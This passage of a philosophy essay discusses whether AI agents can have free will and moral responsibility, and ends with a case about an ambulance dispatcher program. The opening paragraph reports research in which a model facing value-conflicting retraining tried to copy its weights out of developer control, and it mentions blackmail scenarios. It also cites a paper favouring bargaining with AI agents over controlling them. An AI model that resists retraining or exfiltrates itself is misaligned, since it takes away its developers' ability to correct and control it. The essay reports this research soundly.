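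Sekatskaya thinks current models already preserve themselves and respond weakly to reasons, but only future ones will have all five features. The evidence for self-preservation includes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus faced retraining that conflicted with its values. In one setting, it tried to copy its weights out of the developer's control 35–80% of the time, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about the new training objective. This shows that the prospect of retraining can strongly affect what a model does, but not that the model values its own survival in general. In the blackmail scenarios that Macar and colleagues studied, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the outcome.

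The paper concludes that people should bargain with advanced AI agents instead of trying to control them. One can accept its account of free change without accepting that conclusion, because we sometimes have good reason to restrain free people too.

### What libertarians and sceptics conclude

For a libertarian, a deterministic program is not free, even if it examines every goal it has. Adding chance meets one of the libertarian's requirements and makes the program less predictable, but it doesn't remove the designer's influence or give the program any say in the goals chosen for it. Suppose each agent Diana makes has a 90% probability of doing what she wants. If she makes three whose choices are independent, the probability that at least one will do what she wants is 1 − 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or 99.9%.

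Søvik (2022), in *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, explains how a libertarian might give an agent a say in its own goals. People begin life without free will and act on innate desires or at random. They remember which results were good or bad, and these memories make up an "autobiographical self" that influences later choices. Those choices add to the self, so a person gradually becomes a cause of her own character. Søvik thinks a robot without consciousness could develop in the same way, provided its world is not deterministic.

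On this account, an agent is freer the more strongly its autobiographical self takes part in deliberation, and the more independent that self has become through earlier deliberation. Deeper deliberation can therefore make an agent freer, but only if the agent remembers its choices and uses those memories. A model that reasons for six hours and then forgets everything adds nothing to such a self. Kane also requires the agent to have been torn between reasons it endorses when making the undetermined choices that shape its character, which he calls self-forming actions.

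Søvik doesn't claim that this freedom makes blame deserved, but follows the philosopher Manuel Vargas, who thinks we hold people responsible in order to cultivate good behaviour. The usual objection is that we might then punish an innocent person whenever doing so had good effects. Vargas answers that, as a general practice, it works best to influence those who caused the harm. A sceptic can accept that answer, because it is about which practice works and not about whether anyone deserves blame.

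Sceptics conclude that nobody, including Ernie, has the free will needed to deserve blame. Mickelson thinks the zygote story supports this conclusion but doesn't show that determinism is the reason Ernie lacks free will. In Mickelson's view, the reason is constitutive luck, which means luck in being the kind of person he is. Ernie did not create himself in the way that freedom requires, and this would still be true if the laws of nature had left some things to chance. If free will requires self-creation, no amount of deliberation can give an agent free will, because the agent must already exist and have some way of deliberating before it can begin.

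Pereboom's scepticism is optimistic, according to the *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*. Such sceptics can still care how well an agent deliberates, because an agent that can explain and revise its reasons is answerable in the weaker sense. More reflection could therefore make a machine more answerable.

### Does a free agent have to be conscious?

An agent's goals may have to matter to it to be its own, and that may require feeling. But List thinks free will doesn't require consciousness. We can describe his three conditions for free will (intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control) from the outside, whereas consciousness means having experiences from the inside. He thinks a system could in principle meet these conditions without experiencing anything, or have experiences without choosing or controlling anything. People are both free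 and conscious, but he takes this to be a fact about people and not part of what free will means.

Some philosophers think that agency requires consciousness, and if they are right, so does free will. List prefers to leave consciousness out of the definition of agency. This is useful for studying machines because it lets us ask whether a machine is an agent separately from whether it is conscious, but choosing a definition can't refute anyone who thinks these are the same question.

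Most people seem to connect free will with consciousness. In an experiment that Joshua Shepherd published in 2015, participants imagined robots that look, talk and act just like humans. Some read that the robots feel pain, have emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate, and others read that the robots do none of these things. A robot called Sal then finds a wallet and either steals or returns it. Nahmias and colleagues report that participants tended to judge the conscious Sal free and responsible, and blameworthy for stealing the wallet or praiseworthy for returning it. Those who read about the non-conscious Sal tended to deny him free will and responsibility in either case.

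Sal behaved identically in both conditions, so the description of his inner life must have changed participants' answers. But the two descriptions differed in several ways at once. Participants who read that Sal doesn't consciously deliberate may have concluded that he doesn't really weigh his options, and denied him free will for that reason. To test this, an experimenter could describe one robot that deliberates carefully but feels nothing, and another that feels pain and joy but acts without deliberating.

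Nahmias and colleagues studied which features of consciousness people care about. According to Conscious Entities' *Feeling free* (2019), people gave most weight to subjective experience, especially emotion. If so, a robot that reasoned longer would not seem much freer to them unless they thought it also felt something.

Nahmias and colleagues think emotion may matter because free agents act on what they care about. Peter Strawson tied responsibility to feelings such as resentment, gratitude and guilt, and we may find it hard to resent someone who could never feel guilty. Emotion explains why consciousness might matter for freedom better than reasoning does, because a robot might reason just as well without being conscious. But Sripada defines caring largely by what it does. Our cares give rise to many of our other desires, and we want to keep them. A robot without feelings could meet that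 part of the definition, but it would have more trouble with Sripada's further claim that we feel a loss when our cares change.

Consciousness can also mean something that doesn't require feeling. Information is *access conscious* if an agent can use it widely, in reasoning, deciding and reporting. Levy thinks responsibility requires this kind of awareness of the facts that make an act right or wrong, and that feeling is irrelevant. Someone who gives a guest peanuts without knowing about her allergy lacks this awareness, however vivid his experiences are. More deliberation could help a machine meet Levy's requirement by making it aware of such facts, but we have no reason to expect it would produce feeling.

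### Free, but not responsible

List holds that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. For him, free will helps us describe and explain what an agent does, whereas responsibility concerns how we should judge it. His three conditions don't mention morality, and great apes plausibly meet them. An ape may want a fig, see two ways to get it and choose one. If it takes the fig from a weaker ape, we don't think it deserves blame, because it has little capacity to think about right and wrong.

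Hakli and Mäkelä list capacities that philosophers have thought necessary for moral agency. Going by their list, an agent with moral understanding might need to recognise moral reasons, reason about them, follow rules and be aware of its own responsibility. They list planning and deliberation separately, under rationality and action, and an agent could improve at both without understanding morality any better. If the ape considered ten ways of getting the fig instead of two, it would have more options but no better grasp of why the weaker ape's hunger counts against taking it.

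Language models are a harder case because they can discuss right and wrong at length. If Lazar is right about how well they reason, some may already have, or soon have, part of the capacity that apes lack. But a model may understand a reason without being disposed to act on it, and Keshet would add that its words don't count unless it can take them as its own. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, whose view Hakli and Mäkelä describe, thinks that grasping morality requires both having feelings and knowing when they are appropriate. If he is right, moral understanding requires consciousness, and a machine could meet List's conditions for free will without ever meeting those for responsibility.

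### Who answers for the caller's death?

Suppose the operator limits the original dispatcher, with equal weights, to one step instead of two to save money on computing. The program sends ambulance A to the first caller. The second caller waits 20 minutes instead of 6 and dies, although she would have survived a six-minute wait. The operator knew the limit would sometimes cause delays like this.

| View | The program | The operator |
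|---|---|---|
| Reasons-responsiveness | Not to blame, because it can't understand moral reasons | To blame, if she could recognise and respond to the reasons against the limit |
| List's account | Not free, because a simple rule explains what it does as well | Can be responsible, as a free agent capable of moral thought |
| Responsibility strategy | Needs a different setting, since blaming it would achieve nothing | Responsible, because she can understand the objection and change the limit |
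| Libertarianism | Not free, because it is deterministic | To blame only if her choice was free in the libertarian sense |
| Free-will scepticism | Doesn't deserve blame | Doesn't deserve blame either, but has to justify the limit and put things right |

The program is not to blame on any of these views, but they differ on what the operator deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that accounts of responsibility usually describe people whose actions have clear and direct consequences, and that technology complicates this. The operator's connection to the death is less direct, because she changed a setting, perhaps months earlier, and never dealt with the caller. Blame for the death can still be traced back to that choice because she could foresee this kind of harm. If the supplier had assured her that one step was always enough,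 more of the blame might belong to the supplier.

A much more capable dispatcher could understand why the second caller's life matters. If the limit still stopped it from considering her at all, it would have an excuse, because nothing in its deliberation could have warned it. If it knew what the limit could do and could ask for a second step but didn't, it might share responsibility on a reasons-responsive account. For Delarivière, this wouldn't reduce the operator's responsibility. If a friend knowingly gives an assassin the gun, the friend is responsible for helping and the assassin is still responsible for the killing.

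Hakli and Mäkelä would still not hold the program responsible, because engineers gave it its capacities. In a later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they also argue that people and robots can't together form a single responsible agent. The operator therefore couldn't pass her responsibility to a joint agent made up of her and the program.

The operator might also have had a good reason for the limit. Suppose the second step took ten minutes on her hardware, and no faster machines were available. The program would then have sent B, but the first caller would have waited 18 minutes instead of 5, and the second would have waited 16 instead of 20. If the operator set the limit because such delays would cause more deaths than they prevented, the second caller's death is more like that of a patient whom Doctor B treats well but who dies through bad luck.
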